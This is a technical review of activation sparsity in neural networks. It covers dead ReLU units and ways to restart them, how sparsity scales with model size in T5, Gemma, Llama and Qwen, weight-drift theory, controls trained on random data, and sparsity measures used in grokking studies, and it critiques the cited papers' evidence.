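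A model trained with SiLU and switched to ReLU for the last 5 percent of steps had 79.9 percent zeros, and the near-zero rows disappeared. Dead units probably don't explain all of the gap between this model and the ReLU model, which had 94.8 percent zeros. If the live units were equally active in both models, about 74 percent of the ReLU model's units would have to be dead to produce the gap.

Lomeli and colleagues say their method gives better ReLU models than ordinary ReLU training because the dead units disappear. I doubt this is the full explanation, because switching from SiLU to ReLU without the random mixture also removed the dead units, yet they describe the resulting model as uncompetitive.

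### How units switch off

The usual account of the dying ReLU problem is that it happens by accident, when an unusual batch produces a large update that pushes a unit's pre-activations below zero for every input. Wild and Anderson question this account, using records of which units fired at the start and end of training:

| Layer | Fired in the first batch | Turned on during training | Turned off during training |
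|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 0.05% | 83.8% |
| 1 | 93.2% | 1.7% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 2.6% | 22.5% |
| 3 | 89.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 8.5% | 10.6% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 12.2% | 3.8% |

A unit that is silent early in training can start firing later, so early silence is weak evidence that the unit is dead. In layer 5, 12.5 percent of the units were silent in the first batch, and nearly all of them were firing by the end of training. A silent ReLU unit receives no gradient, but the embeddings, the attention and the earlier layers keep learning, which changes the unit's inputs and can push it above zero again.

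Wild and Anderson also base their argument on timing. Few units switched off in the first 8,000 steps, and then the number rose sharply. They say the learning rate peaked during those first steps, when units should be most likely to switch off by accident.

I don't find the timing convincing. The learning rate peaked at step 5,000 and then followed a cosine curve. If that curve spans the full million steps, the rate was still above 99 percent of its peak at step 50,000, so the units that switched off after step 8,000 also did so near the peak rate. The share of silent units also varied with the peak rate across runs. It was 22.8 percent at a peak of 0.001, 27.8 percent at 0.002 and about 30 percent at both 0.003 and 0.005. The large differences between layers are better evidence that the units switched off for a more systematic reason than accidents.

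They also tested whether the silent units still mattered. At step 50,000, they recorded which units fired in the current batch and forced the others, about 30 percent of the network, to stay at zero for the remaining 950,000 steps. Accuracy over the rest of training did not differ statistically from that of a run with no units disabled. When they disabled the same fraction of units at random, performance collapsed.

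The random control shows that the choice of units matters, but it is a weak test because a random mask disables many units that fire often. A stronger test would disable the same number of rarely active units. The original mask may already include some of these, since a unit that fires on one token in 10,000 can look dead in a single batch. Disabling such a unit would hardly change accuracy averaged over all tokens. The result therefore supports removing the silent units to save computation, but it doesn't prove that they never fire.

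A layer with many dead units was not necessarily too wide. In another experiment, Wild and Anderson trained a network, counted the units in use in each layer, and trained a second network with only that many units per layer. Layer 0 used 7,455 of its 32,768 units in the first network and 1,364 of its 7,455 in the second, about a fifth each time. The second network also performed substantially worse. Wild and Anderson suggest that only a certain fraction of randomly initialised units is useful to each layer, so a narrower layer starts with fewer useful ones.

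The first of those networks used 22.7 percent of layer 0, compared with 13.3 percent in the main experiment, although the paper describes the same standard settings for both. So a single training run may give only a rough estimate of the share of dead units.

### Keeping units alive

*The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method called ReDo, which checks for dormant units at regular intervals during training and restarts them. It draws new incoming weights from the original random distribution and sets the outgoing weights to zero, so a restarted unit has no effect on the output until training changes its outgoing weights. ReDo greatly reduced the number of dormant units and improved the performance of the trained agents. Replacing ReLU with another activation function reduced the number only slightly.

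Cetin and colleagues tested two countermeasures against the dead units that appear under an L1 penalty. When the penalty was applied from the start, the share of dead units passed 30 percent within about 1,000 training steps, and stronger penalties raised it further.

Their first countermeasure delays the penalty. The model trains for 5,000 steps without it, and the penalty then grows linearly over the next 5,000. The second restarts dead units gradually. After every training step, it finds the columns of the gate matrix that gave only negative outputs (the paper stores one unit's gate weights per column) and mixes in a little noise:

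$$w \leftarrow 0.9\,w + 0.1\,\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is random noise with the same spread as the initial weights. A unit that stays dead for ten steps keeps about 35 percent of its old weights. The noise can point in any direction, so the unit soon has a good chance of firing on some input.

Both countermeasures removed almost all the dead units, but they had very different effects on sparsity:

| Training | L1 coefficient | Active units per token | Task accuracy | Loss | Speed-up |
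|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 911 | 46.4% | 2.255 | none |
| Penalty from the start | 0.00002 | 29 | 46.2% | 2.297 | 17.9% |
| Penalty with restarts | 0.00002 | 29 | 46.6% | 2.298 | 19.1% |
| Delayed penalty | 0.0003 | 108 | 45.9% | 2.293 | 1.9% |

Delaying the penalty left the model with almost four times as many active units per token and removed nearly all of the speed-up, even though the final coefficient was 15 times larger (ten times, according to the paper's text). The number of active units was still rising during training, and higher coefficients made training unstable.

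Restarting dead units preserved the speed-up. Cetin and colleagues also report a small gain in accuracy, from 46.2 to 46.6 percent, but the loss did not improve, and they attribute similar differences elsewhere in the paper to chance. They call these results preliminary. The case for restarts would be stronger if restarts allowed a heavier penalty without lowering accuracy.

The restarts also show that L0 is a poor guide to the number of dead units. The model has 29 active units per token with or without restarts, but restarts reduce the share of dead units from over 30 percent to almost none. The same amount of activity is then spread over more live units, so each one fires less often on average.

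## How sparsity changes with training and model size

Larger language models are sparser by some measures but not by others. Of three research groups that used different measures and model families, two found that sparsity rises with size and one found almost no change.

### Exact zeros in T5 and vision transformers

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2023) counted exact zeros in the plain ReLU layers of T5, an encoder-decoder language model, and ViT, a vision transformer. ViT normally uses GELU, but switching to ReLU lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

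T5-Base has 24 feed-forward layers with 3,072 units each. Before training, about half of its activations were nonzero, as expected with random weights. After training, an average of 2.7 percent were nonzero, and individual layers ranged from 1.1 to 12.0 percent. The average for ViT-B/16 was 6.3 percent.

In the first encoder layer of a pretrained T5-Base, about 93.5 percent of the units fired on less than a tenth of the 409,600 tokens tested. Dead units did not cause this sparsity, since every unit fired at least once, although the least active one fired on only about four tokens.

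Li and colleagues then changed T5's depth and width separately. In a 32-layer encoder, many of the middle layers had less than 1 percent nonzeros, and no layer in the shallower encoders was that sparse. Widening the feed-forward layers lowered the active fraction (the percentage of nonzeros) but raised L0 (their number), so whether a wider T5 is sparser depends on which measure is used.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because counting exact zeros reveals almost nothing about the SwiGLU models that have since become standard.

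### Little effect of size in small gated models

Luo and colleagues measured CETT-PPL-1%, the sparsity at which perplexity rises by 1 percent, in gated models of five sizes, each trained once with ReLU and once with SiLU. For each model they fitted a curve to the active fraction $A$ after $D$ billion training tokens:

$$A_{\text{ReLU}}(D) = A_0 + e^{\,b - cD^{\alpha}}, \qquad A_{\text{SiLU}}(D) = A_0 - \frac{c}{D^{\alpha}}$$

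Both curves approach $A_0$, the predicted active fraction with unlimited training data. The ReLU curve falls towards it and the SiLU curve rises towards it. The table gives $A_0$ for each model, including a larger ReLU model trained later on nearly 800 billion tokens:

| Parameters | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 6.1% | 40.9% |
| 0.2 billion | 6.7% | 39.0% |
| 0.4 billion | 6.9% | 38.5% |
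| 0.8 billion | 7.2% | 38.3% |
| 1.2 billion | 7.8% | 38.2% |
| 2.4 billion | 6.5% | – |

As model size increases from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the limit rises by 1.7 points with ReLU and falls by 2.7 points with SiLU. At 2.4 billion parameters, the ReLU limit drops most of the way back to its value at 0.1 billion. Switching from SiLU to ReLU changes the limit by more than 30 points at every size, so the activation function affects it far more than size does in these models.

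Luo and colleagues report a sparsity of 93.52 percent for the largest model. They calculated this figure as one minus the model's fitted limit rather than measuring it directly. This makes little difference here, because the curve is within 0.1 percentage points of the limit at 800 billion tokens.

Training on more data makes ReLU models sparser and SiLU models denser. According to the fitted curves for 0.8 billion parameters, the ReLU model's active fraction falls from 10.0 percent after 10 billion tokens to 8.5 percent after 100 billion, while the SiLU model's rises from 32.6 to 37.7 percent.

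The early part of each curve should be read with some caution. Luo and colleagues chose the CETT limit that raised perplexity by an average of 1 percent across the last five checkpoints (saved copies of the model), then applied it to all the earlier ones. The curves therefore track sparsity at a fixed error in each layer's output, and skipping the inactive units may have raised an early checkpoint's perplexity by more or less than 1 percent.

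Larger models also take longer to approach their limiting active fraction, which can exaggerate the effect of size. After 10 billion tokens, the fitted active fraction is 37.5 percent for the smallest SiLU model and 32.4 percent for the 1.2-billion-parameter one. This 5.1-point gap is almost twice the gap between their limits.

### Critical sparsity in Gemma, Llama and Qwen

Szatkowski and colleagues studied much larger models trained by other organisations. The table gives the critical sparsity of the intermediate values for the pretrained models and for versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. Critical sparsity is the highest sparsity that loses no more than 1 percent of benchmark accuracy. The width-to-depth ratio is the length of the residual-stream vector divided by the number of layers. The last column is the share of values left in the pretrained model multiplied by the width of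 its feed-forward layers.

| Model | Width-to-depth ratio | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Active units per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 44 | 50.2% | 50.0% | 3,400 |
| Gemma3-4B | 75 | 58.6% | 62.8% | 4,200 |
| Gemma3-12B | 80 | 69.5% | 78.8% | 4,700 |
| Gemma3-27B | 87 | 74.1% | 84.1% | 5,600 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 128 | 44.4% | 45.0% | 4,600 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 110 | 49.6% | 58.1% | 4,100 |
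| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 51.9% | 62.0% | 6,900 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 37 | 46.5% | 43.9% | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55 | 50.5% | 52.9% | 4,400 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 | 71.2% | 59.8% | 3,200 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 128 | 61.0% | 60.0% | 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 107 | 71.7% | 69.4% | 3,900 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80 | 65.7% | 68.8% | 9,500 |

Critical sparsity rises steadily with model size in Gemma and Llama, and unevenly in Qwen. In Gemma, the number of active units also rises with size, from about 3,400 to 5,600 per layer. The wider T5 models are likewise sparser by percentage but use more units.

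Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that Qwen's uneven trend may come partly from how its width and depth change between sizes. The instruction-tuned models make this less convincing, because they have the same shapes as the pretrained ones but their critical sparsity rises almost steadily with size. The 3B model's figure also drops from an unusually high 71.2 percent when pretrained to 59.8 percent when instruction-tuned, so the higher figure probably reflects training or measurement noise more than the model's shape.

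Effective rank, which is measured without zeroing any activations, also changes with model size. It estimates how many independent directions a set of activation vectors spreads over. As a fraction of the vectors' dimension, it fell with size in Gemma and Llama, so the larger models' activations were more redundant. This doesn't show that they were sparser, because rotating the vectors would leave their effective rank unchanged but could make every value nonzero. The gate and intermediate values also had similar effective ranks, even though the models tolerated much less zeroing in their gate values.

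### What could explain the disagreement

In models that use SiLU or GELU instead of ReLU, sparsity rises with model size, and the studies disagree mainly about how much. Between the smallest and largest SiLU models of Luo and colleagues, it rises by about 0.75 points per doubling in size. Szatkowski and colleagues find that critical sparsity rises by about 2.5 points per doubling in Llama, 3.2 in Qwen and 5.0 in Gemma. Only the ReLU models of Luo and colleagues become slightly denser between 0.1 and 1.2 billion parameters, and Szatkowski and colleagues tested no ReLU models.

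Model shape may explain why Li and colleagues found a clear effect of size and Luo and colleagues did not. The activation function can't explain it, because both results are for ReLU models. Li and colleagues made T5 sparser by adding layers or by widening only the feed-forward layers. Luo and colleagues kept the width-to-depth ratio between 48 and 56 and made every feed-forward layer 2.5 times as wide as the residual stream. Their larger models also had more layers, but the residual stream and the feed-forward layers widened in proportion, so the shape barely changed.

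Luo and colleagues also tested nine width-to-depth ratios in ReLU models with 0.1 billion parameters. The active fraction rose linearly with the ratio up to about 114, then stayed near 8 percent. Deeper, narrower models were therefore sparser, as in T5, although the narrowest had a clearly higher training loss.

However, shape does not explain the rise in critical sparsity. Gemma's ratio nearly doubles between 1B and 27B, which should make the larger model denser, but its critical sparsity is 24 points higher. Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same ratio, but their critical sparsity differs by 7.5 points.

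Training length is also unlikely to explain the gaps. A large SiLU model that stops training early will look too sparse, but the effect should be tiny in models trained on trillions of tokens, as Llama 3 was. The fitted curve for the 1.2-billion-parameter SiLU model is within 0.1 points of its limit after one trillion tokens. Much larger models may converge more slowly, but they would have to be far from their limits to produce gaps of 10 or 20 points.

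The two remaining explanations are the measure and the range of model sizes. Perplexity changes whenever the probabilities a model assigns change, whereas a benchmark score changes only when an answer does. If larger models choose their answers by wider margins, they could lose more activations before their scores fall, even if their tolerance measured by perplexity stayed the same. Size may also matter more above a billion parameters, and only three of the 13 models in the table are as small as those Luo and colleagues compared. Running CETT-PPL-1% on the Gemma models would help separate these explanations.

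### Why training pushes pre-activations below zero

Li and colleagues suspected that sparsity comes from the training process itself, and supported this with a short calculation. Suppose a network's last hidden layer uses ReLU, and unit $j$ adds its activation $a_j$ times a vector of output weights $w_j$ to the output. For a target $y$ and the loss $\tfrac12\lVert \sum_j a_j w_j - y\rVert^2$, the gradient with respect to the pre-activation $z_i$ of an active unit is

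$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = a_i\lVert w_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq i} a_j\,\langle w_i, w_j\rangle - \langle w_i, y\rangle$$

where $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ is the inner product. Before training, the output weights are random, with mean zero, and unrelated to the target or to each other. The last two terms therefore average zero over random draws of the weights. The first term is always positive, so the average gradient is positive, and gradient descent lowers $z_i$.

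Intuitively, an untrained network outputs noise. Reducing that noise brings the output closer to the target on average, so turning down an active unit tends to reduce the loss. A ReLU unit that falls below zero then receives no gradient of its own to push it back up. This argument works for any target independent of the output weights, so it applies to random data as well as real data.

Shvetsov and colleagues extend the calculation to earlier layers. For a fixed input, all the layers after a given ReLU layer act as a single matrix, because each later unit is either on or off. The columns of this matrix can be positively correlated on average, which strengthens the downward push.

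They also explain why the weights themselves become negative, which they call weight drift. The gradient for the weight from unit $k$ to unit $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ik}} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i}\,x_k$$

where $x_k$ is the activation of unit $k$ in the previous layer. If that layer uses ReLU, $x_k$ is never negative. Both factors are then positive on average, so training lowers the weight. Lower weights on non-negative inputs push the pre-activations down further.

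To test this, Shvetsov and colleagues trained a five-layer MLP on random inputs paired with random targets. Its weights drifted negative with ReLU, GELU and SiLU, but less with GELU and SiLU, whose outputs can be slightly negative. The first layer's weights did not drift, as the theory predicts, because its inputs had not passed through an activation function and could be positive or negative.

The proofs cover only the start of training. Shvetsov and colleagues argue that the drift lasts because gradients are largest early, so most of the movement happens before the network has learned much. This plausibly explains the initial drop in activity, but not why SiLU models become denser over billions of further tokens.

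The theory also fits transformers less well than simple MLPs. A transformer's feed-forward layer reads from the residual stream, whose values can be positive or negative, so a downward push on the pre-activations need not make the average weight negative. When Shvetsov and colleagues added a skip connection (a path that carries a layer's input around it) to an MLP, its ReLU sparsity fell from about 60 to 40 percent. GPT-nano has skip connections throughout, yet 89 percent of its pre-activations are negative with ReLU, so something besides the drift may be contributing.

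Batch normalisation can counteract the drift. In ResNet-18, which uses it, only about 43 percent of pre-activations were negative. Shvetsov and colleagues conclude that subtracting the mean suppresses the drift, but their results support this only for batch normalisation. Layer normalisation also subtracts a mean, but a ReLU MLP that used it had 68.6 percent negative pre-activations, close to the 70.8 percent without normalisation. Batch normalisation centres each unit's values across inputs, which corrects a unit that is negative on most of them. Layer normalisation centres the values across units for each input, so individual units can stay mostly negative.

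### How much enforced sparsity networks tolerate

Shvetsov and colleagues also tested whether high sparsity harms performance. They kept only the largest activations in GELU networks, and in ReLU networks they changed the normalisation step to subtract a chosen percentile instead of the mean. Subtracting the 80th percentile, for example, makes 80 percent of the values negative, and ReLU then sets them to zero.

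They collected 79 results from an MLP, ResNet-18, MaxViT-Tiny and GPT-nano, and scaled each score by the best one for that network and method. They then fitted a single curve to the scaled performance at sparsity $s$:

$$\hat a(s) = 0.978 - 0.635\,s^{16.72}$$

They describe performance as nearly flat up to about 70 percent sparsity, followed by a sharp collapse. The formula puts the steep part somewhat higher. It predicts these losses relative to a network with no enforced sparsity:

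| Sparsity | Predicted loss in scaled performance |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2 points |
| 80% | 1.5 points |
| 90% | 11 points |
| 95% | 27 points |

Performance begins to decline at roughly 70 percent sparsity. The curve explains only 57 percent of the variation in the results, largely because the networks differ. At 95 percent sparsity, the plain MLP fell to 10 percent accuracy, no better than guessing, while the same network with a skip connection reached 27.1 percent. GPT-nano's loss stayed nearly flat up to about 91 percent sparsity.

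GPT-nano's flat curve may be misleading, because its score is based on loss, while the other networks' scores are based on accuracy. A 3 percent rise in loss, from 3.26 to 3.36, raises perplexity by more than 10 percent.

Even so, language models can work well at sparsities above 70 percent. Li and colleagues trained T5 models that kept only the 64 largest activations in each feed-forward layer, a sparsity of about 98 percent in T5-Base, and these models closely matched the accuracy of ordinary T5. The 70 percent figure is an average over very different networks, so it is a poor safety limit for any one of them.

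### What networks trained on random data reveal

Sparsity might still come from structure in the training data, for example if units learned to respond to particular objects or words. Li and colleagues tested this by training ViT on altered versions of ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes:

| Training data | Active units | Change from normal training |
|---|---|---|
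| Real images, all labels random | below 10% in every layer | layers 0–4 sparser, layers 5–11 denser |
| Images of random pixels | below 10% in every layer | first four layers sparser, last few denser |
| Endless supply of random images and labels | about 10–20% in layers 4–7 | first four layers sparser, layers 4–7 denser |

Randomising only some of the labels, up to 70 percent, made the network sparser than normal training did.

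The endless random data is the most informative control. With a fixed set of random images, a network can memorise examples, and its units could specialise in recognising them. With endless data, no image-label pair repeats, so memorising doesn't help, and there are no meaningful features to learn. The network can do no better than give every class the same probability. Shrinking its activations is one way to get closer to that, so some sparsity is unsurprising. Even its densest layers were 80 to 90 percent sparse after training, compared with about 50 percent before.

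Training on pure noise can produce most of the drop in activity that training on real data does, so high sparsity is weak evidence that a network's units have specialised in anything meaningful. For the same reason, an untrained network is too lenient a baseline. A network with the same architecture and training procedure, but trained on random data, gives a fairer comparison.

In the first four layers, ViT was denser after training on real images than after training on noise, so learning useful features may sometimes require more active units. In layers 4 to 7, it was sparser after training on real images than after training on endless noise. An average over the whole network could hide these differences between layers.

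Units that fire equally often don't necessarily specialise in similar ways. Two units can each fire on 5 percent of tokens, one only on medical terms and the other on an unrelated mixture. To tell them apart, a researcher has to check which tokens activate each unit and whether the pattern holds on new text. Luo and colleagues assume that units specialise in similar ways at every model size because the distribution of firing frequencies looks similar. They use this assumption to explain why larger models converge more slowly, arguing that there are many more ways to divide a larger number of units into specialised groups.

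## Comparing a small algorithmic network with a large language model

Suppose a researcher measures two feed-forward layers. One is the 512-unit ReLU layer of a network that adds two numbers modulo 113. The other is a SwiGLU layer with 14,336 units, as in Llama 3 8B. The widths and activation functions are real, but I invented the activation figures to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The two illustrative layers

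In the addition layer, 128 units are dead. The pre-activations of the other 384 are cosine waves centred on zero, with equal heights and evenly spread peaks, so half of these units are positive on any input. Cosine waves are a reasonable simplification because *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) reports that in a 512-unit network, a single frequency explains over 96 percent of the variance in most units' pre-activations.

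In the language layer, the gate pre-activations follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, so 84 percent of them are negative. The magnitudes of the intermediate values follow the heavy-tailed distribution of a squared exponential random variable, with many small values and a few large ones. No unit is dead. Within each layer, all the output columns have the same length, so the size of an activation also measures how much the unit contributes.

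Here is how the comparison changes with each correction:

| Illustrative figure | Addition layer | Language layer | Which looks sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero activations | 37.5% | 100% | addition |
| Positive pre-activations | 37.5% | 16% | language |
| Units holding 90% of the L1 norm | 26.7% | 33.2% | addition |
| The same, among live units | 35.6% | 33.2% | language, slightly |
| The same, minus a random baseline | +3 points | −27 points | language |

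### Correcting the raw figures

The addition layer looks far sparser than the language layer when we count nonzero activations. But the language layer uses SiLU, which almost never outputs an exact zero, so about 100 percent of its activations would be nonzero whatever it had learned. Comparing signs instead makes the language layer look sparser, but this overcorrects, because a unit with a negative gate pre-activation can still contribute if its up value is large.

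**Threshold.** Top-p treats both layers alike, since it keeps the largest activations until they hold a chosen share of the L1 norm. The result depends heavily on the share:

| Share of the L1 norm | Addition, all units | Addition, live units | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 6.9% |
| 80% | 22.1% | 29.5% | 21.5% |
| 90% | 26.7% | 35.6% | 33.2% |
| 99% | 34.1% | 45.5% | 64.7% |

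With all units included, the language layer is sparser at the 50 percent threshold, the two are about equal at 80 percent, and the addition layer is much sparser at 99 percent. A researcher who reported only one threshold could therefore find either layer sparser. The curves cross because the layers' values are distributed differently. A few large values dominate the language layer, but it also has a long tail of small ones. In the addition layer, the active units have fairly similar values and the others are exactly zero.

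At 90 percent, L0 is 137 in the addition layer and about 4,760 in the language layer, a 35-fold difference. Most of this gap disappears when L0 is divided by the number of units, because the language layer is 28 times as wide.

Hoyer sparsity needs a separate correction because its formula depends on width. It is 0.47 for the addition layer and 0.60 for the language layer. Averaged over many random subsets of 512 language units, the language layer's score is still about 0.60. The formula alone would raise the score to 0.62 at this width, but a small subset usually misses the most extreme values, which lowers it again. On a single token, one subset's score typically differs from the average by about 0.05, so one random subset isn't enough.

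The addition layer's 128 dead units, a quarter of the layer, make its other units look more selective than they are. Leaving them out raises the layer's share of active units from 26.7 to 35.6 percent, just above the language layer's 33.2 percent, and lowers its Hoyer sparsity from 0.47 to 0.38.

**Random baseline.** In a ReLU layer with random normal pre-activations centred on zero, 32.3 percent of the units account for 90 percent of the L1 norm. The live addition units are slightly denser. Their Hoyer sparsity of 0.38 is also below the random value of 0.46, because a cosine wave has no extreme peaks.

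The language layer should be compared with a baseline that has the same gate pre-activations but random up values. In this baseline, about 60 percent of the units hold 90 percent of the L1 norm, and Hoyer sparsity is 0.35, lower than the 0.47 for an untrained SwiGLU layer with gate pre-activations centred on zero. When the pre-activations have a mean of −1, about three quarters of the gate values lie between −0.28 and −0.1, so they are similar in size. Making most gate pre-activations negative can therefore make a gated layer less concentrated, whereas it makes a ReLU layer more concentrated.

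At first, the addition layer looked sparse and the language layer looked completely dense. By the end of the comparison, the language layer was much more concentrated than chance and the addition layer slightly less so. This result depends on the distributions I chose, so real layers could give a different one.

Even the addition layer could have a different distribution. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that ReLU networks trained on modular addition learn input weights close to square waves, which jump between two values. If a unit adds two ideal square waves, one for each number, its pre-activation is positive on only a quarter of the inputs. The share of live units active on an input would then fall from 50 to 25 percent on the same task.

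### All possible inputs against a sample

A researcher can count the addition network's dead units exactly by running all 12,769 inputs. In a language model, a unit that is silent on sampled text might still activate on other text, however large the sample. The two counts should therefore have different labels, such as "dead on all 12,769 inputs" and "silent on one million tokens from 2,000 documents".

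The exact count applies only to activations at the equals sign, where the network gives its answer. Ignoring the other positions is harmless in a one-layer transformer because their feed-forward outputs cannot affect that answer, but in a deeper network, later attention layers could use those outputs.

The full grid of inputs also includes pairs that the network never saw in training. Nanda and colleagues trained on 30 percent of the pairs, or about 3,830. A unit can be silent on all of those and still fire on some of the other 8,900. Counting dead units separately on the training pairs and the unseen pairs would reveal such cases.

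A larger sample of text would still differ from a uniform grid. Every pair appears once in the grid, so each number appears in the first position 113 times. A unit that responds only when the first number is 57 therefore fires on 0.9 percent of inputs, as does a unit that responds only when the first number is 58. In text, a unit that responds only to "the" fires far more often than one that responds only to a rare surname, even if both units are equally selective.

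Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, build this unevenness into some of their artificial data. They argue that language data contain very many features (properties of the input), all rare but with very different frequencies. In one version of their data, the frequency of the $i$-th feature is proportional to $i^{-1.1}$, so the 500th of the 512 features is about 930 times rarer than the most common. If each unit detected one of these features, the units would differ greatly in lifetime sparsity, entirely because of the data.

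The mean L0 over the grid gives every pair the same weight, while the mean over text mostly reflects common words. Averaging first for each vocabulary token, as Luo and colleagues did, and then over the vocabulary gives a figure more comparable to the grid mean. But it gives rare tokens the same weight as common ones, so it no longer describes typical text.

A researcher could also run the language model on all 12,769 additions, written as prompts, and record the activations at the last position. The two networks' inputs would then match closely, and the count of silent units would be exact for those prompts. But the results would describe only how the model handles one kind of arithmetic question, and units that respond to French or legal text would probably look dead.

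### What small-network studies measure

Many studies of grokking and toy models report sparsity, but often of something other than unit activations. Those measurements aren't comparable to L0 for a language model's activations.

Nanda and colleagues compute the Gini index for two weight matrices. The index is high when a few frequencies account for most of the weights. They divide training into three phases and find that the index rises sharply in the last one, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removes what the network used to memorise its training pairs.

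The finished network relies on five of 56 possible frequencies (9 percent), and 433 of its 512 units (85 percent) closely follow one of those five. The network is therefore very sparse in frequencies but uses most of its units. If the pre-activation waves are roughly centred on zero, about half of those 433 units will be active on any given input.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes the inputs that activate such a unit as approximate cosets, sets of numbers reached by taking a few equal steps from a starting point. The pattern can be perfectly regular and still cover a large share of the inputs.

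Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, also measure frequencies. They trained three networks to add modulo 97 and calculated how much of the energy in the embeddings, the learned vectors that represent the numbers, lies in the five strongest frequencies:

| Network | Energy in the top five frequencies |
|---|---|
| Transformer | 98.5% |
| MLP with GELU | 74.7% |
| MLP with ReLU | 75.6% |

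Random embeddings would have about 11 percent of their energy in the top five frequencies, so all three networks are far from random. The evidence is too thin to support Manir and Rupa's suggestion that attention makes the transformer sparser, because each figure comes from a single run and the transformer had a different optimiser and much stronger weight decay. One of the transformer's five frequencies is zero, which is a constant offset rather than a wave. These figures describe only the embeddings, so a transformer at 98.5 percent could still have dense feed-forward activations.

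In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) count the units that remain after pruning, rather than the units that respond to an input. They trained a network with 1,000 ReLU units on sparse parity. The input is a list of 40 values, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of three of them. The network has to learn which three. After training, they removed units in order of incoming weight size, smallest first, for as long as every prediction stayed the same. They call the number of units left effective sparsity, so a low number means a sparse network. Over five runs it was 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8.

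A construction from the same paper shows the gap between that count and L0. Three values of 1 or −1 have eight possible combinations, and eight units can solve the task if each detects one combination. Exactly one unit then fires on each input, so L0 is 1 while effective sparsity is 8. The closest counterpart for a language model is functional sparsity, but Merrill and colleagues remove the same units for every input. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) adds to the confusion over names by listing their measure as weight sparsity.

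Jermyn and colleagues measure how selective a unit is. They know which features their artificial data contain, so they can present one feature at a time. For each unit, they divide its strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. A unit that responds to only one feature scores 1, and they call a unit monosemantic if it scores above 0.999.

The small networks reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic units. One network with 1,024 units had a single monosemantic unit for 503 of its 512 features and two for another five. Others, trained with lower learning rates, had many units that responded to a large share of the features. Networks that perform equally well can therefore differ in sparsity. Monosemantic units can't be counted directly this way in a language model, because nobody has a complete list of its features.

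A few grokking studies measure unit activity. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) defines activation sparsity as the share of activations below a threshold, averaged over the training examples. This works for ReLU, but because the formula doesn't take absolute values, it would count every negative intermediate value in a SwiGLU layer as inactive, regardless of magnitude.

Measured sparsity also depends on the stage of training. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, tracked the share of inactive units in a 256-unit ReLU network that added modulo 53. According to their results section, the share falls quickly while the network memorises and then rises, but their abstract and conclusion state that it falls as the network generalises. I would trust the results section, which describes the whole curve and fits other work. *Grokking in the Ising Model*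 (2025) reports that many units became inactive during grokking in networks trained on a physics problem. With standard initial weights and no weight decay, sparsity did not change and the network did not grok.

Some measures of grokking cannot be applied to large models. One example in *Two Speeds of Learning* is local complexity, which counts the regions of input space in which a network behaves like a single linear function. It requires a piecewise linear activation function, so it cannot be used with SwiGLU.

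### One algorithm, different numbers of units

How a network is trained can change how many units it uses, even when the task and the learned algorithm stay the same. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (*Grokking Can Be Steered*, 2026) trained networks to add modulo 31, with 256 ReLU units in the hidden layer they measured. They computed the participation ratio of the lengths of the units' outgoing weight vectors, using the same formula as Treves and Rolls's activity fraction. The ratio is 1 when all the lengths are equal, and multiplying it by the layer's width gives the effective number of units.

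With standard training, the effective number of units was about 154 of 256, and 84 units were nearly unused, with outgoing weights less than a tenth of the average length. Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradient of each unit's incoming weights to the same length, which raised the effective number to 254. Both networks added by combining waves, but accuracy on unseen pairs fell slightly with the rescaling, from 99.8 to 97.6 percent.

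The proposed explanation is that weight decay shrinks the units that receive small gradients. The standard training used Adam and added the decay to the gradient before Adam rescaled it, which made the decay relatively stronger for these units. Rescaling only the decay for each unit had the same effect as equalising the gradients, which supports this explanation.

A measure based on weights could miss a change in activity, so Sager and colleagues also multiplied each unit's outgoing length by its mean absolute activation. The participation ratio of these products rose from 0.34 to 0.81. The products come closer to measuring what each unit contributes, but they average over inputs before units are compared. The ratio would be 1 for a layer in which a different unit fired on each input, even though that layer is as sparse as possible on every input.

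In the same experiment, equalising the gradients made individual units sparser in frequencies on average, even though the computation spread over more units. The strongest frequency accounted for 88 percent of the energy in an average unit's input weights, up from 67 percent. The network as a whole, however, relied on more frequencies. Keeping only its six strongest frequencies gave 69 percent accuracy, compared with 86 percent for standard training.

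Pruning results depend on training in the same way. In networks with 2,048 units, Sager and colleagues removed units one by one while accuracy stayed above 95 percent. This left 33 to 98 units after standard training and 138 to 229 after training with equalised gradients. The size of the smallest working subnetwork, which Merrill and colleagues measure, therefore depends on the optimiser as well as the task.

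There is some evidence that this extends to language models. In one with 30 million parameters, 24 percent of the feed-forward units were nearly unused with the coupled form of weight decay, compared with 0.9 percent with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient. Nanda and colleagues also used AdamW, so the 84 unused units out of 256 may be a poor guide to their network.

### Calibrating a measure on synthetic data

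One way to test a sparsity measure is to apply it to artificial data with a known answer. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, did this for features represented as directions in activation space. Sparse coding tries to recover these features by describing each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned dictionary.

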